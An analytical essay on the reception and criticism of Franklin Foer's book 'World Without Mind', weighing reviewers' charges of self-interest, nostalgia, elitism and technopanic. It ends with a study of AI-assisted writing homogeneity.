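# Reception and criticism of Franklin Foer's "World Without Mind"

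## What the book argues and what reviewers praised

In *World Without Mind: The Existential Threat of Big Tech* (September 2017), the American journalist Franklin Foer, a staff writer at The Atlantic who twice edited the liberal magazine The New Republic, argues that Big Tech, by which he means Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, has become a set of monopolies that damage independent thought, privacy and the writing trades. Reviewers disagreed sharply. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, called the book vital in The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), while Adam Thierer's review for the libertarian magazine Reason was titled *Franklin Foer's Tech-Panic Manifesto* (2018). Others had mixed views, including the Kirkus Reviews critic, who found the book "capably argued if perhaps too familiar" (*World Without Mind*, 2017).

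### From data to citizens

Foer's argument is a chain of claims that begins with data. The companies record what people search for, read and buy, and often where they have been. In The Verge's interview *Franklin Foer on how Silicon Valley is threatening our humanity*, Foer compared this record to an x-ray of the soul and said that the more a company knows about someone, the easier that person is to manipulate. The record also keeps rivals out. In a passage that Anderson quotes, Foer argues that no challenger will ever match Google's search results because none has Google's history of past searches.

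The companies then use what they know about people to predict and steer their behaviour. Foer told Brooke Gladstone of WNYC Studios that Facebook built its news feed to work out from users' data what gives them pleasure or anxiety, and to rank what they see accordingly. In his account, the companies arrange the options and people choose among them; he does not claim that anyone is giving orders. He gives everyday examples in Washingtonian's *Franklin Foer Wants to Brake the Internet* (2017): Facebook favoured video over the written word because it could sell advertising against video, and Netflix places its own productions among the French films it knows a subscriber likes. Foer does not object to algorithms as such, and told Hope Reese of Nieman Lab that he likes Spotify's. He told her he worries that algorithms determine who wins and loses in markets, news and culture, and that people are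 not sceptical of something they cannot see.

Better prediction holds attention for longer, which brings in advertising. Foer told Publishers Weekly (2017) that companies are in an arms race, extending their surveillance to get more data and using it to keep people clicking. In Washingtonian, he cited a figure that Facebook and Google had captured 99 percent of the growth in digital advertising, leaving 1 percent for everyone who produces news and ideas. He argued that they did this by making everything free to users, which pushed down the price of information and made the two companies the gateway to it. Their knowledge of readers then won them the advertisers. Newspapers in this position lose revenue from both sales and advertising.

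Foer calls a company a "knowledge monopoly" if it dominates how people find, sort and buy information and ideas. As Anderson points out, he uses "monopoly" in its everyday sense, not the legal one. A knowledge monopoly is also a gatekeeper, which means it decides what gets published or noticed. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, used to scorn elite gatekeepers, but Amazon chooses which books to promote on its home page and in its recommendations, which Foer calls "tremendous cultural power."

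Editors come to depend on traffic that Facebook and Google can cut off by changing a formula. In *When Silicon Valley Took Over Journalism*, an essay for The Atlantic that he adapted from the book, Foer admits to checking Chartbeat, which tracks readership in real time, while brushing his teeth. He describes how the killing of a lion named Cecil generated some 3.2 million stories as one outlet after another looked for an angle. Writers' pay has suffered too. Foer told Publishers Weekly that publishers paid his first book advance in thirds and have since split advances into smaller and smaller installments. A contributor to the Dublin Review of Books highlighted a discovery from The New Republic's archive that reviewers earned $150 per review in the 1930s, the same sum American websites were typically paying some eighty years later.

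Foer's argument ends with citizens, who become easier to fool when their feeds confirm what they already believe and a weakened press cannot correct them. His deeper worry is about privacy, and he takes it from Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who was both a theorist of privacy and a critic of monopoly. In *Franklin Foer Has Some Scores To Settle With Facebook And Big Data*, Foer told Sam Bromer that people who know they have an audience bend their opinions to please it and so become less able to form their own. They lose contemplation, by which he means sustained, private, uninterrupted thought.

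This is the "existential" threat in the book's subtitle. Foer told The Verge that he means something less explosive than nuclear war or the other threats to humanity's survival that the word usually describes. He said that people without privacy or free will, merging with machines that four or five companies control, would at some point "cease to be identifiably human." When Andrew Keen, in *Franklin Foer on the Existential Threat of Big Tech*, suggested that this might be overdramatic, Foer answered that he meant "existential" quite literally.

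Some links in the book's argument are easier to test than others. Advertising shares and writers' fees are on record, but it is much harder to show whether a person who is watched and interrupted all day loses the capacity for independent thought, and the book's title depends on that claim.

Foer builds a history of ideas around this chain, with a chapter each on Google, Facebook and Amazon. John Fanning, in the Dublin Review of Books' *The Hive Mind* (2018), picks out three unexpected figures who connect its parts. Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher, represents the dream of reducing reason to mechanical steps. Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968, represents the counterculture's dream of wholeness, which Foer says turned into a taste for monopoly. Brandeis supplies the remedy. After watching recordings of founders such as Larry Page and Mark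 Zuckerberg talking to audiences, Foer decided that the real danger was their collectivism, a love of the network with little concern for the individual in it. Most critics of Silicon Valley focus instead on its libertarians.

Foer's proposals include stronger antitrust enforcement, a habit of paying for journalism, and a Data Protection Authority to limit what companies may collect and do with personal data. He also hopes tastes will change, as they did when some shoppers turned against processed food. The final chapter, "The Paper Rebellion," recommends reading in print, which companies do not monitor.

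### Hachette and The New Republic

Two events in 2014 led Foer to write the book. The first was Amazon's dispute with the publisher Hachette over the terms for selling e-books. Amanda Foreman, in *Stay silent and soon Amazon will be telling the world*, a Sunday Times column from that year, accused Amazon of quietly "disappearing" certain Hachette authors to force the publisher to give it larger discounts. Foer had himself published a book with Hachette. He told Publishers Weekly that he had been fairly agnostic about Amazon until then, and that thinking about its power made him notice how Facebook and Google were distorting his own work as an editor. In October 2014 he made his case in a New Republic cover story headlined "Amazon Must Be Stopped." *New Republic Urges Government Action to Stop Amazon*, David Grogan's report for booksellers, summarised Foer's argument that Amazon resembled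 the monopolies of the late nineteenth century but was a newer kind, and that only a "robust regulatory state" could deal with it. Foer also partly blamed customers, who he said were enjoying the benefits too much to think about the dangers.

The other event was his break with Chris Hughes. Hughes had roomed with Zuckerberg at Harvard, co-founded Facebook, and bought The New Republic in 2012, at 28. He brought Foer back as editor, and at first the two agreed to ignore web traffic and spend money on long reporting. By Foer's account in the Atlantic essay, the magazine's losses then put pressure on Hughes, who wanted more readers quickly and installed a data specialist to help find them. The magazine began running pieces on Super Bowl advertisements and Chipotle's menu. Foer writes that Hughes eventually told him they were now a technology company, though Hughes denies saying this.

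Foer accepts some of the blame. He had a weakness for paying writers well to travel the world, and he told Reese that tighter spending might have led to a different outcome. This complicates the lesson he draws, because a magazine that had hired beyond its means would have been short of money with or without Facebook.

Accounts differ on how Foer left the magazine. In December 2014 Benjamin Freed of Washingtonian reported that Foer had announced his resignation in a memo, saying that his vision and the owners' plans "meaningfully diverge." Days later Poynter (2014), a news site about journalism, reported that Hughes and his chief executive, Guy Vidra, had removed him. In the Atlantic essay, Foer writes that he learned from a colleague that Hughes had already hired a replacement, who was offering people jobs over lunch in New York, and that he resigned before Hughes could fire him. But he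 told Publishers Weekly, "I got fired." These accounts are largely consistent, since Hughes had decided to replace Foer and Foer resigned first. Most of the editorial staff left too. Vidra announced that the magazine would become a "vertically integrated digital media company" and cut its print issues from twenty a year to ten.

### Arriving with the techlash

Foer says he handed in the manuscript around 1 November 2016, a week before Donald Trump won the US presidency. He told The Verge that he then realised he had written a book about fake news and Trump's rise, and that he went back to amend it. Penguin Random House lists the publication date as 12 September 2017.

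By then public, press and political opinion had begun to turn against the large technology companies, a shift known as the techlash. Fanning noticed that even The Economist, usually a defender of muscular capitalism, had run pieces in 2017 with headings such as "Big Tech: Big Trouble" and "Global Tech-Lash." Foer told Knowledge at Wharton that the election and the argument over Facebook's role in it had set off a real backlash against the company. Thomas Goetz, in *At the Mercy of the Tech Gods*, a mixed review for the journal Democracy, called the book "exceptionally well-timed" because Amazon had announced in June 2017 that it would buy the grocer Whole Foods for $13.7 billion. The deal unnerved shoppers who had never thought about e-book contracts.

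Foer deserves some credit for foresight because he was attacking Amazon's power in 2014, two years before the 2016 presidential election, but the book's passages on Trump and fake news are partly hindsight.

### What reviewers liked, and where they hesitated

Tim Wu (2017), in *Book Review*, for Columbia Magazine, valued the book's warning about concentrated power. Wu, who has written histories of the information industries, placed Foer in an American tradition of fearing such power that goes back to the Revolution. He allowed that the thesis might strike some readers as "maybe a touch paranoid," since most people see companies like Amazon and Facebook as businesses that want to sell things or show advertisements, not as missionaries. He answered that tools shape the people who use them, and that most people's daily tools now come from a few firms whose ambitions he compared to Henry Ford's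 at his most spiritual. Wu was not a detached judge, since Foer draws on his work and Wu wrote an endorsement for the publisher.

Jon Gertner's review for The Washington Post, which also ran in the South China Morning Post as *Book review*, found the heart of the book in Foer's remark that people who outsource thinking to machines are really outsourcing it to the organisations that run them. This point survives Wu's objection, because even a company with no philosophy and no aim but money has reasons its users cannot see for recommending one thing over another. Gertner's reservations were that the four firms look more like oligopolies than monopolies to an economist, and that strict regulation seemed unlikely any time soon.

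Other admirers focused more on Foer's account of the founders' beliefs. Steven Zeitchik of the Los Angeles Times, whose review is excerpted on Book Marks, read the book as an exposure of an ideological agenda and thought that Foer "builds a strong philosophical case." He also found some alarmism, theories that might seem a little too grand, and too much about journalism in the later chapters. Damon Linker, a former contributing editor at The New Republic, treated the book as a cautionary tale about hubris in his review for The Week, *The genius and stupidity of Silicon Valley*. He argued that Page and Zuckerberg know a great deal about sorting data but almost nothing about what moves people or how they live together politically. He thought most of Foer's suggestions worthwhile but doubted that any simple solution would do.

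Foer sometimes writes as if the founders' beliefs drive the companies and sometimes as if those beliefs are a cover for profit, a tension that favourable reviews mostly pass over. He told The Verge that big firms captured the counterculture's ideas and that the vision became "all about making money." The ideological explanation makes the founders more interesting characters, but the commercial one is easier to defend.

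Foer's portraits of people also won much praise. In *'World Without Mind' Is An Urgent, Personal Polemic*, written for NPR, Jason Heller admired the psychological profiles of Bezos, Zuckerberg, Page and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, along with shorter biographies of people such as the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays. He thought they made the abstract parts human, and he liked the book's urgency. But he wanted more on how activism might counter the companies, and he could not help seeing the book as retaliation against Hughes.

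Anderson enjoyed the book's exposure of hypocrisy, especially that of Bezos, who disparages gatekeepers while being a very powerful one. Anderson also accused his own trade of repeating Silicon Valley's talking points, and called Creative Commons, a set of licences for sharing work freely, a scheme to cripple copyright. Another favourable review, in the Washington Independent Review of Books, took the opposite view of Creative Commons, listing it among the truly democratic alternatives to the monopolies.

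In The New York Times Book Review, John Herrman called the book a "sneakily persuasive manifesto" and found its headlong tour through computing, media and the philosophy of mind slightly delirious "but genuinely enjoyable." He was less sure of its view of the press. He saw nostalgia for an era hard to locate outside Foer's memory, and little curiosity about the new kinds of media that grew as The New Republic declined. He asked whether the proposed Data Protection Authority was idealistic, crazy or impotent, and suggested that it could be all three.

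Penguin Random House promotes the book with praise from the journalist Steve Coll, the novelist Howard Jacobson, the psychologist Adam Alter and Wu, who says Foer is asking "the most important question of our times." None of these tributes contains a reservation, and Wu's does not mention the paranoia he mentioned in his review.

The publisher's description on Libby's library catalogue page for *World Without Mind* lists the book as a New York Times Book Review Notable Book of 2017 and as one of the year's best according to The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and NPR. The two New York Times honours are probably the same. All three outlets had already published favourable reviews of the book, by Herrman, Zeitchik and Heller.

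## The charges of self-interest, nostalgia and elitism

Many of the book's critics criticized Foer himself. They said he was settling a score, missed a world that had treated him well, and wanted an educated few to set standards for everyone else. Each charge also bears on part of his argument, and some weaken it more than others.

### Self-interest

Even admirers such as Heller suspected a grudge. Thierer wrote that Foer's time under Hughes was the foundation for his attack on a whole industry.

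Foer was open about his feelings. Heller quotes a line from the book, "I don't want to deny my anger either." When Keen asked whether losing his job had coloured his view of the companies, Foer said "Of course!" and told him, "My argument flows from experience." In *The Resistance*, Alex Tighe's 2018 interview with him, Foer said that he was angry at the companies but had no real anger at anyone he knew, and that finishing the book had brought him no catharsis.

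A grudge is a good reason to check Foer's claims, but it doesn't make them false, and the figures on digital advertising don't depend on who cites them. His anger matters more in his account of what went wrong at The New Republic, because he is the chief witness. Stephen Schmalhofer, who works in venture capital and reviewed the book for the conservative Kirk Center, sympathised with him but was not fully convinced that an obsession with data and revenue was the main problem. He suspected that the magazine lacked a clear mission to guide its editing and its search for money. He also wondered whether Foer had seen any chance to use the new data to serve his readers better.

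Foer later conceded some of this. He regretted the overspending and told Tighe he had been "suckered" into trying to turn a small magazine into something closer to The New Yorker.

Revenge against Hughes cannot fully explain Foer's argument, however, because he was already making it before their break. His cover story on Amazon appeared in October 2014, two months before he lost his job, though as a Hachette author he had a personal stake in the Amazon dispute. He also told Bromer that he had absorbed the basics of predatory pricing from his father, Albert Foer, an antitrust lawyer to whom he dedicated the book.

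Anyone who discounts Foer for his interests should treat his critics the same way. Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, when his review appeared in Reason. His byline on the magazine's website now names the R Street Institute, a think tank he joined in 2022, according to R Street's *Adam Thierer*. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* (2021) lists Mercatus among 58 groups funded by all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon, according to the companies' disclosures for 2015 to 2021. Google's 2025 list of the groups that receive the most from its US policy team includes Mercatus, R Street and the Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine.

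These lists name recipients without tying any payment to Thierer's review. His earlier work at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, before Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer* begins its account of his career in 2010, could explain his opinions without any payment. Foer also had an indirect link to Google's money. Stephen Phillips, in the Dublin Review of Books' *Saving the Mind from Big Tech* (2017), notes that Foer was a fellow in 2016 at the New America Foundation, a think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google and its parent company's chairman, Eric Schmidt. Days before the book came out in the United States, New America dismissed Barry Lynn, a critic of Google, after Schmidt had complained about him. Google and New America denied any connection. Regardless of why Lynn was dismissed, Foer's case shows that a writer can take a fellowship at a Google-funded institution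 and still attack Google.

### Nostalgia

In his Guardian review, Ben Tarnoff argued that Foer looks back too fondly on the old gatekeepers. He pointed to The New Republic's record, the press before the Iraq war and the voices editors used to exclude. This charge weakens Foer's argument more than the first does, because his case against the new gatekeepers rests partly on a comparison with the old ones.

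The New Republic supported the invasion of Iraq. In November 2006, during Foer's first year as editor, its editorial *Obligations* stated that the magazine "deeply regrets its early support for this war." In *The New Republic 'Fesses Up* (2006), a Mother Jones writer credited the editors with taking responsibility. By the editors' own account, the magazine had long favoured using American power to stop mass slaughter and applied that principle to Saddam Hussein, so the original mistake cannot be blamed on web traffic.

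The New Republic's record on race was worse. Jeet Heer reviewed a century of it in a 2015 essay for the magazine itself. Under Martin Peretz, who owned the magazine for decades, the editorial staff was almost entirely white and male, and many had come from Harvard. In 1994 Peretz and his editor, Andrew Sullivan, ran an extract from *The Bell Curve*, which claimed that differences in IQ between black and white Americans were largely genetic. Staff members fought the decision, but won only a compromise in which the magazine printed critiques alongside the extract. Only one of the critics was a scientist with the background to judge the claims. Heer argues that the magazine's name gave the book unearned prestige.

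The following year Ruth Shalit wrote in the magazine that The Washington Post would have a nearly all-white staff if it hired strictly on merit. About half of the 28 Post employees she interviewed wrote in to say she had lied about or misrepresented what they told her. The New Republic printed only a fraction of their complaints. The black writers Peretz's magazine published came mostly from the conservative end of black opinion, and Heer names Toni Morrison and Cornel West among those who never wrote for it.

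When news of Foer's departure broke in December 2014, the essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates wrote on Twitter that, to a reader, the magazine's coverage was like "someone talking about you as though you weren't in the room," because black people literally were not. S-USIH (2014), a blog run by historians of American ideas, reproduced his remarks. It added that Foer's centenary anthology of the magazine, *Insurrections of the Mind*, had left out the articles that Coates and others remembered, while a similar collection from The Atlantic had reprinted some of that magazine's most disputed pieces. That omission is better evidence of nostalgia than anything in Foer's tone, because he chose what went into the anthology.

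Foer's own record as editor was mixed. Heer credits him and two other recent editors with "a strong improvement in coverage of race," but women were poorly represented among the magazine's writers. Poynter's *Many publications are still ‘Dudeville,’ VIDA says in annual count* (2014) reported that women wrote about 18 percent of the magazine's bylined pieces in 2012 and about 25 percent in 2013, while the number of women reviewing books fell from nine to four.

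Heer had his own interest, as he was writing for the staff that had replaced Foer's. But readers can check most of his evidence in print, and he praises Foer, whom his new employers had pushed out. He also finds that the magazine published a wide range of black writers in its early decades and covered the civil rights movement well. Editors can let writers in as well as keep them out, and much depends on whom the owners hire.

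Tarnoff's examples therefore disprove any claim that the old gatekeepers were reliably wise or fair, but they do not show that the platforms are fairer. The S-USIH contributor did not think Hughes's overhaul, which had nothing to do with race, brought justice to the magazine's black critics. Josh Trapani, in the Washington Independent Review of Books, considered Foer's claim that the old system was more democratic than one in which anyone can publish and almost nobody can make a living. He observed that Foer had spent his career as a gatekeeper and that aspiring writers far from New York or Washington might disagree. Yet he thought the claim had some merit, because an unknown author who publishes a novel online may find no more readers than one who leaves it in a drawer, and he suspected that writers now have the worst of both systems.

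In The Millions' *Will the Internet Destroy Us All?* (2018), Sarah LaBrie used the same history to criticize Foer himself. She argued that he wrote from "relative privilege" because he had established himself before journalists needed Twitter to promote their work, and that the exclusion of others at The New Republic may have helped him advance. She also placed him in the generation that built the online media industry he now attacks, since he started out at Slate when Microsoft owned it, and doubted that he would be the one to fix it. LaBrie's point explains why he might overlook how the old system harmed other people. It is much less relevant to whether Facebook has too much power, and she shared many of his fears about that.

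Paul Horwitz, a law professor at the University of Alabama, made a different complaint in Commonweal in November 2017. Horwitz is nostalgic too, and remembers the thrill of buying the Sunday New York Times on a Saturday night. But he objects that Foer blames the technology companies and excuses journalists and readers. He points out that the Times had decided to cut many of its copy editors and abolish its public editor, the in-house critic of its failings, saying that followers on social media could act as the watchdog. It had also hired more columnists and encouraged reporters to keep up Twitter feeds. Horwitz accepts that newspapers first changed in order to survive, but he thinks they then persuaded themselves that the changes were good. He also faults readers, who he says show with every click that they prefer poor material to good.

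Foer is less protective of his profession than this suggests. He told Reese that the ethos of journalism was "probably not as strong as we thought it was," though he also said that Facebook and Google worm their values into any organisation that relies on them for traffic. Horwitz's complaint still matters for the remedy, because weakening Facebook will not bring back copy editors or a public editor if editors now prefer to work without them.

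Horwitz also found the book's ambitions oddly small. Foer writes about the fate of individuality and democracy, but the people he most wants to save are "intellectuals, freelance writers, investigative journalists, and midlist novelists" (novelists who sell respectably without becoming famous). Horwitz agreed that the country needs more investigative reporters, but he could not see why free will should depend on midlist fiction. Foer's answer, given to The Verge, is that people need the words of journalists and authors to be contemplative at all. This argument works well for reporting, which somebody has to keep producing, but less well for novels, because a reader can think just as deeply with old books. Horwitz himself had turned from the Times to Ovid, Gibbon and Philip Larkin.

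Phillips reports that Foer calls both the objectivity of newspapers and the solitary genius of authors "shams," but useful ones, because they push journalists towards honesty and writers towards achievement. This is a much better defence of the old ideals than nostalgia. A magazine that professes high standards gives its critics something to hold it to, and The New Republic eventually published an apology over Iraq and an indictment of its record on race. But the pretence also did harm. *The Bell Curve* benefited from appearing in a magazine with a reputation for seriousness, and the apology for Iraq came more than three years after the invasion.

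### Elitism

Foer's model for changing the culture is the organic-food movement. He tells Keen that Americans were once in awe of TV dinners, which were convenient and tasted good. Decades later, they realised that companies had engineered the food in ways that made people fat, and that producing it had damaged the environment. Some shoppers then began to pay more for food grown with greater care, giving up some efficiency for quality. Foer thinks journalism has reached the TV-dinner stage, with publishers designing articles to make people click, and he hopes for "an organic movement for the mind."

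The model depends on status. In a passage that Phillips quotes, Foer observes that caring about food has become a mark of social standing, and asks "why can't concern for books, essays, and journalism acquire the same cachet?" Readers who wanted that cachet would pay for good work, which would support its producers, and treating producers better would improve what everyone consumes. Foer gave Reese a precedent from the book industry, which hired Edward Bernays to revive its sales after the stock market crash of 1929. Bernays worked with architectural, home and women's magazines to make bookshelves a sign of middle-class life, since people with shelves would presumably want books to put on them.

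Tarnoff objected that this is a lifestyle choice, and that Foer's fear of collectivism leaves him without collective remedies. The first objection is hard to answer, since Foer himself told The Verge that better eating began as a very "elite" phenomenon, and people who cannot afford the farmers' market still eat processed food. Horwitz doubted that Alice Waters, the chef who championed local ingredients, had the answer to changing the technology industry. Keen asked whether Amazon might buy a Whole Foods for the mind, as it was then buying Whole Foods itself, and Foer's reply did not address the possibility.

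The second half goes too far. Antitrust enforcement and a Data Protection Authority are collective remedies, and Foer dislikes Silicon Valley's collectivism for merging minds into a network, which has little to do with workers bargaining together. When Bromer asked about unions, Foer said he was "definitely pro-union." He had noticed that few people in newsrooms have grey hair, and thought journalists leave because the pay cannot support a family or a long career. Publishers then hire young people to rewrite other outlets' stories, the cheapest kind of journalism. He thinks unions that make longer careers possible are also fighting for quality.

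Foer told Reese that everybody should have access to the news and that everybody should pay for it, as they pay for food. He thought government subsidy was worth considering, and pointed out that the United States has given newspapers cheap postage since the early republic. He said there would always be an expensive, high-end version of the news, and he accepted this because a healthy public needs healthy elites. Foer does have collective remedies, but he hopes the culture will change through what individuals buy.

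Foer does not apologize for his elitism. When The Verge's interviewer suggested that resentment of elites had helped to elect Trump, Foer agreed that people were right to resent them. He said elites had neglected their job and championed the market blindly, and that the solution was "better elites." He wanted intellectuals to stop diluting their work to make it popular. He told Tighe that "we need to be unabashedly elitist," though he was then on his way to debate a libertarian at an evangelical college in rural Virginia, where he hoped to win over an audience hostile to elitist thinking.

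Foer's account of worth is less consistent. He told The Verge that giving people whatever they want is dangerous, and that a culture needs standards about what is worthy. In the same interview he said that paying for something is a pretty good sign that it is worthy. But payment can only show that people with money value something, and many people pay for gossip and propaganda, so willingness to pay cannot be the standard that corrects the market.

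Foer makes a stronger case when he discusses who can afford to write. Phillips reports his warning that shrinking advances and fees could leave American letters to people with trust funds, which would make the culture more elitist in the ordinary sense. Unions and subsidies could help by raising pay, whereas a fashion for expensive magazines might mostly benefit writers who already have jobs at them. Money alone would not broaden access to the profession, though. Heer describes a magazine that kept recruiting from Harvard while Harvard grew more diverse. Foer does not explain in any of these interviews who would choose the better elites.

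## The charges of weak evidence, exaggeration and technophobia

Other critics questioned whether Foer understood the technology and whether people are losing the ability to think. Steven Poole (2017) made the most detailed complaints, in *Big Tech's Heavy Hand*, a review for The Wall Street Journal. He thought Foer alternated between good arguments and scaremongering, perhaps because Foer's feelings were still hurt.

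### Poole's objections

Poole complained that Foer adds little to earlier critics and barely credits them. He named Adam Greenfield, who wrote about information processing colonising everyday life; Evgeny Morozov, who attacked the belief that technology can solve social problems; and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has long argued that people give away too much personal data. Poole read Foer's line "The time has arrived to consider the consequences of these monopolies" as the boast of a man who thinks he is the first to have the idea.

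This is partly unfair. Greenfield's book came out in 2017, after Foer had handed in his manuscript. The line also appears in Foer's (2017) Washington Post essay, *How Silicon Valley is erasing your individuality*, after the remark that "we've spent too long marveling" at the companies. There he seems to be scolding the public, himself included, and he credits the entrepreneur Eli Pariser with the idea of the filter bubble. But Poole is right that the arguments were familiar, though that doesn't affect whether they are true. Thierer lists more than a dozen earlier authors who made similar arguments, but he allowed on the Technology Liberation Front blog that Foer had at least brought them together in one book.

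Poole also found Foer poorly informed about computing. Foer seems to treat "algorithm" as recent jargon, but Poole dates the word to the nineteenth century. This is a small slip in a book that traces the dream of mechanical reasoning back to Leibniz. Poole thought Foer made a bigger mistake in citing Google's autocomplete as an example of the company's skill in artificial intelligence. He called autocomplete "simply applied statistics," because the search engine suggests whatever other users have most often typed.

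That distinction no longer works so well. A simple autocomplete counts past searches and suggests the most popular ending for the words entered. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, also predicts what text comes next. In training, it predicts the next fragment of a text, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, it can continue a sentence that nobody has written before, which a table of past searches cannot do. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, a critical essay on chatbots, calls them "prediction machines," and the description is fair. Both systems use statistics, but a language model has to learn much more to predict well. Poole was right that a popularity count is a poor example of machine intelligence, but its use of statistics cannot be the reason.

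Poole's point about bias has held up better. He accused Foer of credulously describing Google's "brain" as "unhindered by human bias," when AI systems routinely reinforce the biases in the data they learn from. Foer also contradicts himself. He writes, in a passage Gladstone read to him on *On the Media*, that an algorithm "reflects the minds of its creators," and he told her that algorithms can replicate their engineers' racial and gender biases. Poole's explanation is still the better one, because unprejudiced engineers can train a system on prejudiced material.

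Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are exposed to this problem on a large scale. Researchers at Cornell University asked Indian and American volunteers to write about subjects such as their favourite food and holiday. Those who used an autocomplete tool powered by ChatGPT wrote more like one another and closer to Western norms, and their most common answers were pizza and Christmas. Poole had thought autocomplete too simple to count as AI.

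Poole objected most strongly to the claim that the companies are destroying the possibility of contemplation. He said he could switch off his phone's notifications and think about whatever he liked, and that arguing otherwise assumed people are helpless machines. He also noted that Foer himself writes, on the book's last page, "The contemplative life remains freely available to us."

Foer's two statements cannot both be true as written. He could still argue that constant interruption makes contemplation harder and rarer. His recommendation of books on paper makes sense only if people can choose contemplation anyway. But he offers little evidence even for this weaker claim about interruption. He told Keen that everyone he knows aspires to detach from their phone, which is evidence only about a magazine journalist's acquaintances.

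Foer goes further in an extract from the book that Gizmodo published, writing that algorithms "are meant to erode free will" by sparing people the effort of choosing. Keith Spencer asked him to explain this for Salon's *Franklin Foer's "World Without Mind" describes how algorithms erode free will* (2017). Foer answered that Amazon shows a shopper A or B instead of the whole range, and that a lender who might once have met an applicant now enters a name into a system and gets an answer. These examples are weak, because a small bookshop also offers a narrow choice and the applicant never had the power to decide on the loan.

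Facebook's experiments are better evidence for Foer's argument. In the extract, he says the company removed positive words from some users' feeds and negative words from others, and concluded that both groups' own posts then matched the mood of their altered feeds. Facebook's researchers also suggested that a single message on the site might have contributed to a 0.6 percent growth in voter turnout between 2006 and 2010. An effect of that size leaves nearly everyone's behaviour unchanged, so it does not show that free will is eroding. It could still decide a close election if a company showed the message only to one side's supporters. Poole's advice about notifications does not help against this kind of influence, since Foer reports that 60 percent of users did not know the feed's algorithm existed.

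### Panic and technophobia

Thierer thought the whole book was an example of technopanic, an exaggerated public fear of a new technology. He cited the sociologist Frank Furedi, who has traced worries about inattention back to 1710, and concluded that each generation "somehow muddles through" before finding some new medium threatening. Keen raised a similar objection with Foer, saying that writing, printed books, the novel, cinema and television had all prompted apocalyptic forecasts, but culture and authors always seemed to survive.

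The date 1710 shows that the worry about inattention is plainly old, but it is less clear that the people who worried about it in the past were wrong. The critic Thomas May (2016), in *Paying Attention*, quotes a passage in which Furedi explains that the Oxford English Dictionary's first citation for "inattention" is from the Tatler in that year, in an entry that couples it with indolence. That is a complaint about character, and the passage mentions no new technology. In a longer essay, *The crisis of attention*, Furedi (2016) describes moralists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries condemning inattention as a moral failure and adults fretting over children who ignored their elders.

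The blog The Frailest Thing made this reply before Foer's book appeared. Its post *Distracted from what* (2016) endorses the writer Alan Jacobs's complaint that Furedi never asks whether the earlier fears were justified, and adds that a problem is still a problem if earlier generations had it too. Past false alarms are a good reason to demand evidence for the next alarm, and Foer often supplies too little. But they cannot show that the next alarm is false, and some alarms come too late, as Foer thinks they did with processed food.

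The same blogger took more seriously one of Furedi's questions, about what people are being distracted from, and suggested that people may be distracted partly because they have no higher purpose to give their attention to. This is more awkward for Foer than Thierer's list of past panics, because if it is right, breaking up Facebook would free many hours that people would spend on some other amusement.

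When Keen asked why today was different, Foer replied that earlier tools had been extensions of their users, whereas today's tools "filter the world for us" and belong to companies that run them for profit. But newspapers also filtered the world and had owners who wanted profits. Foer gave Salon a stronger version of the argument, saying that newspaper readers knew somebody had decided what was important, while on Google and Facebook it is mysterious who decides and why. The companies also know far more about each reader than any newspaper did. These differences are real, but they justify closer scrutiny of the companies more clearly than a forecast of lost humanity.

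The charge of technophobia is easier to answer. Foer told Reese, "I'm not anti-algorithms," and called algorithms neutral procedures that benefit people all the time. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the previous decade's inventions were "monuments to human creativity" and that nobody can fight the flow of technology. In *Why it’s time to panic about the power of big technology* (Chotiner, 2017), he said he objected to "our present course with technology" and not to technology itself. Zeitchik also read the book as a case against technology firms, "but not, crucially, technology itself."

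Foer's use of "neutral" needs careful reading. He told NPR, in an interview that appears as KQED's *The Existential Threat of Big Tech*, that people build algorithms to serve human purposes and that the platforms only pose as neutral. As an example, he said Google began publishing its own restaurant reviews and then placed them above Yelp's. This is consistent with his use of "neutral" if he means that sorting by rule is harmless in general, but that any particular set of rules serves whoever wrote it.

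Foer does accept the label of Luddite, which Thierer might have chosen for him, but in a milder form. He told Keen that people need "a moderate, workable version of Luddism," by which he meant deliberate periods of disconnection for a few hours, not smashing machines. His own come from reading on paper, though he was receiving notifications from Twitter and Apple News as he wrote that answer. Poole had recommended much the same thing when he described switching off his notifications. Unlike Poole, Foer thinks individual self-control is not enough when the products are, as he told Keen, "engineered to addict."

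### Pandering and sameness

Thierer also accused Foer of contradicting himself. Foer writes that the companies make products that pander to their customers' tastes, then worries about homogenisation a paragraph later. Thierer could not see how firms could give a diverse public all the different things it demands while denying it any real choice.

In his Washington Post essay, Foer argues both that news sites pander to their readers and that they have come to resemble one another. He links the two claims by arguing that the sites rely on Facebook and Google for traffic, so they rush to produce whatever does well there. His examples are the endless articles about a photograph of a mysteriously coloured dress and the *Game of Thrones* recaps that seemingly every site published. The claims don't contradict each other, because the sites became alike by chasing the same readers with the same sort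 of data.

Foer says something similar about politics. He thinks Facebook has nurtured two "hive minds" whose members agree with each other and punish dissent. "Homogenization" is a loose word for this, since the two camps are very different.

Thierer still has a point, because pandering can increase variety when a company profits from minority tastes, as Netflix does when it recommends French films to a subscriber who likes them. Foer does not say when pandering will increase variety overall and when it will reduce it. Thierer also asked whether alternative viewpoints are scarce online, given how many critics complain about extreme ones. Foer's examples show that popular stories multiplied, but not that unusual ones disappeared.

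Experiments with generative AI have since tested whether a tool can please individual users while making their work more alike. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native speakers of English to write creative metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI system, and some thought of their own metaphors and used the AI only to help explain them. The researchers then converted each metaphor into numbers that represent its meaning and scored how similar it was to the average of the others on the same topic.

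| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI polished explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

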